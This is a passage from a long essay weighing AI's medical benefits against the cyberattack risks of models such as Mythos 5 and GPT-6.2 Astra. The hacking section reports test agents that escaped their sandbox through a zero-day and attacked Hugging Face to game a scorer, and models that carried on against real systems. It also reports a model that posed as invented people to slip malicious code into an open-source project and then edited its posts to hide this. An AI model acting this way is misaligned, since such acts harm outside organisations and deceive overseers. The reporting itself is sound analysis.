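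Anthropic's models produced a set of designs in a day or two, but making and testing them still took weeks, so the main delay in the laboratory is no longer design. The company also acknowledges that many obstacles to faster drug development are in policy and operations, where better science does not help much.

AI could do more by improving each drug candidate's odds of success. If one candidate in ten succeeds, a company that takes ten into human trials can expect one drug. If better targets raised the odds to two in ten, it could expect two drugs from the same number of patients. Testing twenty candidates at the original odds would also yield two, but it would take twice as many patients and doctors, and there aren't enough volunteers for some diseases. Mythos 5's hypotheses may therefore eventually matter more than the speed of its designs, though only trials can show whether they raise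 the odds.

### Promises and the cost of waiting

A sceptic can fairly say that society is being asked to accept a present danger in return for cures that don't exist yet. The evidence so far supports much of this objection. The drug that has got furthest in development came from specialised systems, and the proteins from general-purpose models have passed only the first of many tests. Executives still talk as though the remaining progress were almost certain. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expects medical models to improve tenfold within two to three years.

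Even a perfect molecule that Mythos 5 designed in June 2026 could not have reached patients by December, so it would be unfair to treat the lack of an approved drug as evidence that the new models don't work. Society would have rejected earlier drug technologies in their first decade if it had waited for approvals before counting any benefit.

Defenders of the models also argue that gains compound. A model that helps with hypotheses, designs and laboratory analysis saves some time at each step, and the results of one experiment help it choose the next. Laboratory work shows early signs of this. Anthropic's 354 binders are a sizeable addition to public collections, the two largest of which held about 770 in total, and future design tools can learn from these binders. However, gains can compound only as fast as the slowest step allows, which in medicine is usually the trial. Progress may be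 much faster in diagnosis, where developers can improve the software between one patient and the next.

The other half of the reply is that delay kills patients. People with lung scarring are dying now, and if a better drug is coming, more will die each month it is delayed. This argument is sound where withholding a model would hold up a treatment. Keeping Mythos-class models from everyone for a year would not have delayed rentosertib, and hospitals could have gone on testing diagnosis with older models. It would have delayed whatever drug candidates researchers first find with the new models, and so would have harmed patients who need those drugs in the 2030s. Those patients matter as much as any others, but nobody knows yet how many there are.

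Microsoft is training a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, and plans to release it in 2027. If that model diagnoses as well as general-purpose models and cannot break into computers, hospitals will have no reason to accept a model that can hack just to get help with diagnosis. Scientists looking for new drug targets might still have a reason to accept such a model.

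## What harm AI hacking has done so far

Some of the harm that people fear from AI hacking has already happened, though most has not. In some of the known cases, a person used a model to attack someone, while in others a model attacked someone even though the people running it never intended that. Safety classifiers and vetting are meant to stop malicious customers, so they are little help against unintended attacks.

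How much a case counts against AI depends on what would have happened without AI. A theft that would have succeeded anyway counts for less than a break-in that no human wanted. On present evidence, the technology outages of November 2026 don't count at all, since neither the American government nor the affected companies found signs of a cyberattack.

### People who used a model to attack

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that spies were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them. Anthropic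 did not name the victims or say what the spies did with the information they took, so outsiders can't tell how much damage the break-ins caused.

The model mainly supplied labour. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If every four hours of the model's work needed ten minutes of review, one person could in principle keep 24 such attacks going at once. In practice the spies had to check the work more carefully, because the model often exaggerated its successes and sometimes made them up. For instance, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery.

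The group could probably have broken into the same few places without AI, because it was well funded and relied mostly on standard hacking tools that anyone can get. But it would have needed more people or more time, and might have attacked fewer of the 30 targets. Anthropic worries more about groups with less money and skill, which could use the model to attack on this scale when they otherwise wouldn't attack at all.

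The campaign took place almost seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even Opus 4.6, which is poor at writing exploits, came out after the campaign. Withholding the strongest models would not have protected these victims. To protect them by rejecting a technology, society would have had to give up ordinary AI programming tools, which many people who object to Mythos use every day.

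In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, the Korean lawyer 이 (2026) describes a later attack, which Google disclosed in September 2026. An intruder who had got into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. A human team might have managed the same theft, but probably not before the victim's staff returned to work the next morning.

Of these cases, AI seems to have mattered least in the one with the biggest loss. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, calls it the biggest cryptocurrency hack in history and attributes it to North Koreans.

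The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* summarises what Binance found. The operation began in June, and the thieves got into engineers' computers using a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement. On October 20 they also used one of Binance's own AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that the use of this tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps required an AI model.

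Segal's company sells software that looks for suspicious activity during video calls, so it benefits when people worry about fake interviews, but that gives Segal no obvious reason to play down the role of AI. Segal's point is only about what the theft required. The thieves may still have used a model in private, perhaps to write the fake recruiter's messages, and Binance could not have seen this.

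Other commentators gave AI a larger role, on less evidence. The day before Binance published its findings, 이 wrote that the thieves had probably used AI hacking tools, because they had broken into such a prominent exchange. The fake interview is a more ordinary explanation. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that AI was helping attackers and that cryptocurrency businesses suffered three or four hacks a day. That figure covers all hacks and doesn't show how many would have failed without AI. Roberts expects AI to make such crimes much worse soon, but that fear doesn't explain this theft.

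The theft would probably have gone ahead without AI, perhaps by a different route to those two computers. A model with its hacking skill removed might have helped the thieves just as much as Binance's tool did, because even an AI assistant that can barely program is useful to an intruder if its owner has given it access to many of the company's machines.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a large test on ExploitGym of its models' ability to write exploits. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools to work through a task by themselves. Each was supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents had set up a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

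Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written on July 16 before the company knew whose AI agents had broken in, reports that the intruder reached internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use. Dubach's later *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) lists five customer datasets, a database and some of the company's source code repositories among what the agents reached. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or released software, but it had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. The agents also got into four accounts on other companies' services. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack.

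Wijk and colleagues, who read transcripts at OpenAI's offices, concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks, and these agents had started looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI's first explanation, on July 21, was incomplete: it said the agents had been trying to steal the solutions to the test (OpenAI, 2026). The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90 percent of those active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in anyway.

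This attack would not have happened without AI, because no person wanted it. Hacking skill also mattered most in this case. OpenAI had not given the agents direct internet access, and they escaped by finding and exploiting a zero-day in the software meant to contain them. Agents with the same tendency to cheat but less skill would probably have remained contained.

None of the limits on public use would have protected Hugging Face. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off its classifiers and made the models less likely to refuse. The two models known to have taken part were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. A law that let companies train such models but kept them from the public would have left this risk in place.

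The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had entered the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests.

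| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A company's credentials and several hundred rows of live data | Carried on, in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | A security company's credentials, then more of its systems; the model's harmful code ran on 15 real computers | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | One company's internet-facing application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

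Two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings.

Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) describes the two companies' incidents as differing in seriousness. Anthropic agrees, and attributes its own mostly to the faulty test setup. Anthropic is judging its own conduct, but breaking out of a sealed environment does differ from leaving one that was already open. The models also used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so any competent criminal could have done the same to these organisations, and perhaps one eventually would have.

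But because the techniques were basic, reducing models' hacking skill may not be enough to make them safe. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7, whose hacking skill it had tried to limit, did the most serious damage of the three models. Mediocre hacking skill was enough because the victim's defences were poor and the model carried on after recognising that the company was real.

The AI Security Institute found a similar problem in its own tests two days before Anthropic published. According to its *Incident Report*, researchers set seven models a security challenge in a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. They deliberately left the internet connected and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In ten runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. Nine of these runs involved Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in all, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

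In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, software that anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. In another case, a member of the public was suspicious of a file and opened it only in an isolated environment built for examining such files.

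AISI found no harm to anyone, apart from any lost time and worry for the people involved. But it described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on alert people rather than on a technical barrier. If a tired maintainer had approved the code, everyone who installed the next version could have been at risk. As with Hugging Face, no human had wanted the attack, so it would not have happened without the model.

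Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in about a fifth of its runs at AISI, while Anthropic found six cases in 141,006 runs. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the test conditions differed. AISI had connected every run to the internet and had mistakenly worded some tasks so that they seemed to have no legitimate solution, whereas most of Anthropic's runs probably gave the model no real target to reach. In later AISI simulations, which put no real system at risk, GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects in 29.2 percent of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The behaviour is evidently not limited to one company's model, but nobody yet knows how common it would be in ordinary use.

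Some incidents are probably missing from the public record. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but two of the organisations in Anthropic's review did not know about their incidents until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic carried out the review only because of what had happened at OpenAI, and other developers may not have searched as thoroughly. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

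### A break-in for $168

Tests of what models can do are evidence about feared harm rather than harm that has happened. The most worrying result so far came on December 1, 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in all 12 of its attempts without human help.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says that the Zero Energy network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their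 own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to resist attack for much longer.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That estimate covers only running the model, and a criminal would have other expenses.

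The conditions favoured the models in three ways. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that the public version has. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A real company's staff might notice an intruder well before 15 hours had passed. The result therefore does not show that an OpenAI customer could use the model to break into a real company's network.

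A low price can make up for a poor success rate, though. Suppose a criminal had an unrestricted copy of the model, and only one attempt in a hundred worked against real companies. The expected cost of each successful break-in would be:

$168 ÷ 0.01 = $16,800

Many ransom demands are far higher than that. Each of the 99 failures could alert a victim or leave evidence for the police, but a criminal working from a country that doesn't prosecute such crimes might not care much.

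At present, that criminal would have to steal the model or get past its safeguards. Jack Clark expected Chinese open-weight models to match Mythos a year to a year and a half after other companies did. If GPT-6.2 Astra's skill spreads after a similar delay, anyone could download a model with that skill between late 2027 and mid-2028. This is a rough guess, since the delay could be shorter or longer.

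The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how results in simulations carry over to real networks. GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take over the simulated Zero Energy network, but it was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, a real technology company with its own security staff. The comparison is loose because GPT-5.6 Sol had help from a more capable prototype and hundreds of other agents. Still, the attack counts against the idea that simulated networks are always easier to break into than real ones. The simulation also left out defenders who could respond, as Hugging Face's did when they found the agents and removed them.

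The test had no security team, so it is less realistic for a large bank than for the small hospital with the old scanners. The hospital may have nobody watching its network overnight, and an intruder who gets in on a Friday evening could go unnoticed all weekend.

### Deaths when hospitals lose their computers

Hospitals are frequent targets of ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Doctors in an affected hospital may lose access to patients' records, test results and scans. Ambulances may have to take new patients elsewhere.

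*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) looked for deaths caused by cyberattacks on hospitals in the United States. It matched a list of attacks with the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme that mostly covers people aged 65 and over. Hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients than usual in the first week of an attack. To measure deaths, the study looked at patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. Patients who arrive later are a poor comparison because an attacked hospital sends some people away, and those it still admits may be unusually ill.

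Normally, about 3 in 100 Medicare patients who go into hospital die there. Among those already in hospital when a ransomware attack began, about 4 in 100 died. From this difference, researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

A statistical estimate can't show which patients would have lived, and it is hard to prove that a cyberattack caused a particular death. In 2020 a woman in Germany died after an attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf forced her ambulance to go to another city. Prosecutors investigated but could not establish that the delay had killed her. The clearest confirmed case since the American study is from London, where criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several hospitals, in June 2024. A year later, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption,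 and that a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack was one of several contributing factors.

As far as is publicly known, AI played no part in any of these deaths, and the American estimate covers years before models could hack. No one is known to have died from the AI incidents described above either. So the known harm from AI hacking is stolen or exposed information, repair costs, and perhaps a small share of the responsibility for a very large theft. The hospital deaths are relevant to the harm people fear, because they show how many might die if AI made such attacks more common.

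The estimate of 42 to 67 deaths over six years works out to between 7 and 11 a year. If AI doubled the number of attacks on American hospitals and each attack did as much harm as before, another 7 to 11 Medicare patients would die each year. The full number would be higher, because this leaves out younger patients, people whose ambulances had to drive further, and everyone outside the United States. Still, both the danger and the medical benefits can be measured in deaths. Patients may die waiting for a blood test if a model helps to shut down a hospital's laboratory, but a better model may also help to find a drug in time to save people with scarred lungs.

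The doubling calculation could be badly wrong if AI changed the pattern of attacks as well as their number. When one hospital loses its computers, nearby hospitals can usually take its ambulances. If cheap, automated attacks shut down most hospitals in a region in the same week, the ambulances would have nowhere nearby to go, and each attack would probably kill more people than earlier ones.

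## Whether the same skill protects more than it endangers

Many people who defend models like Mythos Preview count hacking skill as a benefit in itself, apart from anything the models do for medicine, because software makers can use it to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. But a flaw stays dangerous until somebody has repaired it and installed the repair, and AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others.

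### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, open-source code that programmers build into other products. It checks *certificates*, the digital documents that prove who runs a website or server. Mythos Preview found a flaw in this check and wrote an exploit that forges certificates. Anthropic explained in May 2026 that a criminal could use the exploit to put up a fake bank website that looks perfectly legitimate to the bank's customers.

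When a model finds a flaw like this in open-source software, Anthropic often sends it to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a private report for the project's *maintainers*, the programmers who look after it, many of them volunteers. The maintainers then write a *patch*, a change to the program that removes the flaw, and release it to everyone. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks on average to patch.

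wolfSSL's maintainers have released their patch, but that doesn't by itself protect anyone's devices. Suppose the small hospital with the old scanners also has drug pumps that use wolfSSL to check where their instructions come from. The pump manufacturer has to put the new version of wolfSSL into its own software, test it and release an update. Then somebody at the hospital has to take each pump out of use and install the update.

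AI has greatly sped up the discovery of flaws. It also helps with reporting and repair, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and a model can draft the patch. People still have to review the drafts, since AI-written patches can introduce new flaws (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). When several products share the faulty code, their makers also have to coordinate what they publish and when. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more of these joint disclosures as people use AI to examine the same widely used code.

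AI helps least with installing updates. A model can't free up a pump that a patient is using, or supply an update for a scanner that its manufacturer no longer supports.

### Counting the days of exposure

The danger to the hospital depends largely on its *exposure*, the number of days between an attacker having a working exploit and the hospital installing the repair. If the hospital installs the repair first, its exposure is zero. In this invented example, the maintainers release a repair on day 10:

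| What happens | Exploit ready | Repair installed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker waits for published details | Day 60 | Day 100 | 40 days |
| The attacker uses AI to study the repair | Day 12 | Day 100 | 88 days |
| The attacker uses AI, but the hospital updates quickly | Day 12 | Day 14 | 2 days |
| The maker removes the flaw before the software ships | Never | Not needed | 0 days |

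By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after a patch comes out, which in this example is day 55. An attacker who waits for those details might have an exploit by day 60. But anyone can work out the flaw sooner by checking which lines of the program the patch changed. A capable model might use those changes to write an exploit in two days. According to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that attackers already need only days to exploit a newly discovered flaw, and that AI could reduce this to hours.

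An attacker may not need a model as strong as Mythos Preview to exploit a flaw that has already been patched. Smaller open-weight models have detected some of the flaws Mythos Preview found when shown where to look. Searching a large program without that hint is much harder, and so is writing the exploit, so this doesn't make them as capable as Mythos Preview. But a patch shows everyone where to look, so once it is released, keeping the strongest models from the public does less to protect a hospital that hasn't installed it.

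Releasing a patch sooner can even leave users exposed for longer. Suppose AI helps the maintainers release their patch on day 5 and the attacker again needs two days to write an exploit. If the hospital still updates its machines on day 100, its exposure grows from 88 days to 93.

This result assumes that the attacker learned of the flaw from the patch. If criminals had already found it, the hospital would be exposed anyway, and an earlier patch could only help. So the value of finding a flaw depends on whether attackers would have found it too. Different people sometimes find the same flaw. According to VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, the security firm AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

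### What Project Glasswing has found and repaired

Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing mostly search their own software. The project found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic's latest total, which The Hacker News reported in October. Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because its figures come from a survey of only some partners.

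Outsiders can't tell how many of these flaws the partners have repaired. As Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without announcing it. The results for open-source software are easier to check, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. On November 2 it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
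| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Most of the reports, 3,225 of them, went to maintainers without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws, up from about one in sixteen (97 of 1,596) in May. But over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

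Headlines in November gave a much lower number of repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported VulnCheck's figure of 217. Cornelißen says the figures differ because VulnCheck counted flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure is the better count of patches, but it doesn't show how many people have installed them.

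VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is harder to dismiss. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes how the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's figure of 94.2 percent confirmed flaws is consistent with this, because it covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed and includes real bugs that maintainers don't think are worth fixing.

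False alarms take time away from real repairs. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. In late October, curl began requiring people to report minor and medium flaws publicly because it was receiving an "avalanche" of reports. That saves its maintainers work, but attackers can now read about those flaws before there is a patch.

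Repair goes much faster when an organisation fixes its own code. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its scanning product, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They were using Opus 4.7, whose hacking skill Anthropic had tried to limit, so defenders can get substantial protection from a model that is relatively poor at exploits.

Mythos Preview, the stronger model, seems to find more vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 when it tested Mythos Preview, though the two searches may have differed in length and cost.

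Checking each flaw before reporting it also helps. Cornelißen's group does this when it uses AI to search open-source projects on a small scale, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws it has reported.

### How many attacks this prevented

Discovered vulnerabilities are easier to count than prevented attacks. By November, VulnCheck had identified 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that Anthropic had helped find, and attackers were known to have exploited only two of them. One was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and the other was in a file-sharing program.

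Perhaps the patches arrived in time, or perhaps criminals would never have tried to exploit most of these flaws, in which case finding them protected hardly anyone. The figure is consistent with both explanations, and some attacks may have gone unnoticed or may still be to come.

Just Security estimates that attackers exploit 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities. At that rate, they would have exploited roughly 6,500 to 7,700 of the partners' 129,000 flaws. The number would probably have been lower without AI, because many of the flaws would have gone undiscovered.

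If attackers have capable models anyway, the same repairs prevent many more attacks. That larger benefit should not count in full as a reason to create the models, because part of it is protection against a danger the models created. Kampmark's complaint about a company that makes both the danger and the cure applies to that part, but not to flaws that spies and criminals were already exploiting, or would later have found, without AI.

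### Patching in a hurry

The NCSC expects software makers to release an unusual number of updates as AI exposes old mistakes. Its *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) advises organisations to prepare for patches that address decades of *technical debt*, the insecure or outdated code that companies have put off replacing. The wave seems to have begun. In November the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

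Installing patches quickly reduces exposure, but a patch can break the system it is meant to protect, so careful organisations test it on a few machines first. Faster installation leaves less time for this testing.

Defensive software can also cause harm, and the best-known example is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024. The security company sent its customers an update meant to help its software detect new kinds of attack, but the update was faulty and crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. The outage involved neither AI nor an attacker.

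That failure came from defensive work by a company that specialises in security. The head of computing at the small hospital has far fewer people to test updates. She can install a scanner update the same day and risk the scanner failing while patients wait, or test it for a month first and leave the hospital exposed for that much longer.

### Saxe's case and the official warnings

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that defenders will gain more than attackers if everyone can use the strongest models. Saxe points out that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation with traditional methods, so they have less to gain from AI, while defenders are losing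 and have a strong reason to adopt it.

Saxe adds that restrictions mostly hinder defenders. Attackers can use open-weight models, which nobody monitors, and are unlikely to rely on closed models whose developers watch for abuse and can cut off access. He therefore wants developers to offer closed models with strong hacking skills widely and monitor their use. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, because he considers it more dangerous for democracies to run their computers on Chinese ones.

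As of July 1, 2026, Saxe saw no sign of the crisis that supporters of restrictions had predicted. For several years, attackers had been able to use AI to write convincing fake messages, but this had not transformed their operations.

Official warnings from around the same time were more urgent. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI would transform both attack and defence within months. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*, reports that the alliance called for a response from the whole of society. In August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter on collective defence. *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the letter had more than 100 signatories, who saw a "limited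 window" for strengthening defences. Several of the signatories sell both AI models and security products, so unlike the intelligence agencies, they profit when customers take the warning seriously.

For a while the evidence supported Saxe. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that at the start of November experts had not seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws AI was uncovering. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

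Some details of that rise still support Saxe. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they used were new. Tighter limits on who can use Mythos would have done little to stop these attacks, but ordinary precautions such as installing updates and requiring a second proof of identity at login might have stopped many.

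The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on December 1, followed the news that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the latest models could "possibly – perhaps likely" break into some British companies' networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. The agency said that similar skill would probably reach open models during 2027. It also cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

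Saxe and the agencies agree on much of what organisations should do. The NCSC wants them to disconnect whatever doesn't need the internet, patch the rest within hours and watch for intruders. Saxe's list of neglected problems includes exposed administrator pages, outdated software and poor records of who has logged in. The agencies are mainly warning that defenders have little time, which doesn't settle who should have access to the models. Someone could accept their timetable and still think, like Saxe, that defenders need the best tools immediately.

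Saxe's argument is weakest where it assumes that what holds for defenders as a group holds for each defender. A bank's thousand security engineers don't protect a hospital's pumps, and an attacker can choose the hospital. Skilled attackers can already break in anywhere, but AI still adds to the danger because they are few and their time is limited. It lets them attack more places at once and lets less skilled people join in. Saxe also assumes that attackers will avoid closed models, but the Chinese spies of September 2025 used Claude Code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a week after Saxe's article were running on OpenAI's own systems, without a human attacker to choose a model.

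### Who gains, and when

In the long run, defenders have an advantage that attackers can't copy, because a company can check a program with the strongest available model before selling it. An attacker who later uses the same model will find mostly what the company missed. When the company fixes a flaw before release, nobody has to report it or install a patch, as in the last row of the exposure table. Anthropic expects this to make software far more secure eventually, but says there are new risks in the interim, while flaws are found quickly and fixed slowly.

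The interim could last a long time. Each new AI model may find flaws that earlier ones missed in software that customers already use, and each repair then has to go through the whole process again. Hospitals can also keep equipment for many years, and a scanner bought in 2020 does not benefit from the checks a manufacturer makes on its 2027 scanner.

Defenders therefore gain soonest when the software's maker also installs the fixes. Firefox can update itself, so the people at the small hospital probably got the fixes for Mozilla's 271 flaws without doing anything. Services that run on a large company's computers work the same way. Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many businesses, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its systems. When it fixes one on its own servers, small customers are protected at the same time as large ones.

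Money matters more for equipment that organisations have to maintain themselves. City AM reports that the NCSC expects a divide between organisations that can keep up with AI threats and those that can't. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC partly blames organisations for having bought "tech on the cheap". A rich hospital can pay for spare pumps, a test laboratory and staff to install updates at night, while a poor one may be unable to replace machines it knows are vulnerable.

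The NCSC advises organisations to replace or remove internet-connected systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and until then to assume that someone may already have broken in. The head of computing could follow part of this advice cheaply by cutting her old scanners off from the internet. But she would need a safe way to send out the scans if specialists in another city read them, and an intruder inside the hospital's internal network could still reach the scanners. The scanners will never be patched, so once an attacker has a working exploit, they will stay exposed until the hospital can afford new ones.

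## Whether people agreed to the risk, and whether they must

Nobody asked the patients at the small hospital whether they would accept the risk that a stranger might use an AI model to break into its scanners. The public's objection depends on the moral rule that anyone who imposes a serious risk on others needs their agreement or a strong justification. Whether developers have broken that rule depends on whether people have in some sense agreed to the risk and, if they haven't, on what would justify it.

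### What people told pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late-September survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In it, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27 percent chose the other option, "about right". Someone afraid of losing a job and someone afraid of hackers would both have answered "too fast", so the survey doesn't show how many people had hacking in mind.

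In September, Quinnipiac University asked about a far worse outcome: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. The words "could potentially" make concern easy to express, and people can be concerned without wanting the work to stop. When given four options for what AI companies should do, 30 percent chose stopping development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose slowing down. So something like PauseAI's demand has a lot of support, but well short of a majority.

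In another Quinnipiac question, more closely related to hacking, 52 percent of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent said they worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. Chinese spies' use of Claude Code is an example of the first, and the attack on Hugging Face is an example of the second.

Opinion is different outside the United States, so the claim that the public objects applies only to some countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal overall across 32 countries, and that the same people often felt both. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive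 feelings about AI than negative ones.

### Polls about medicine and risk

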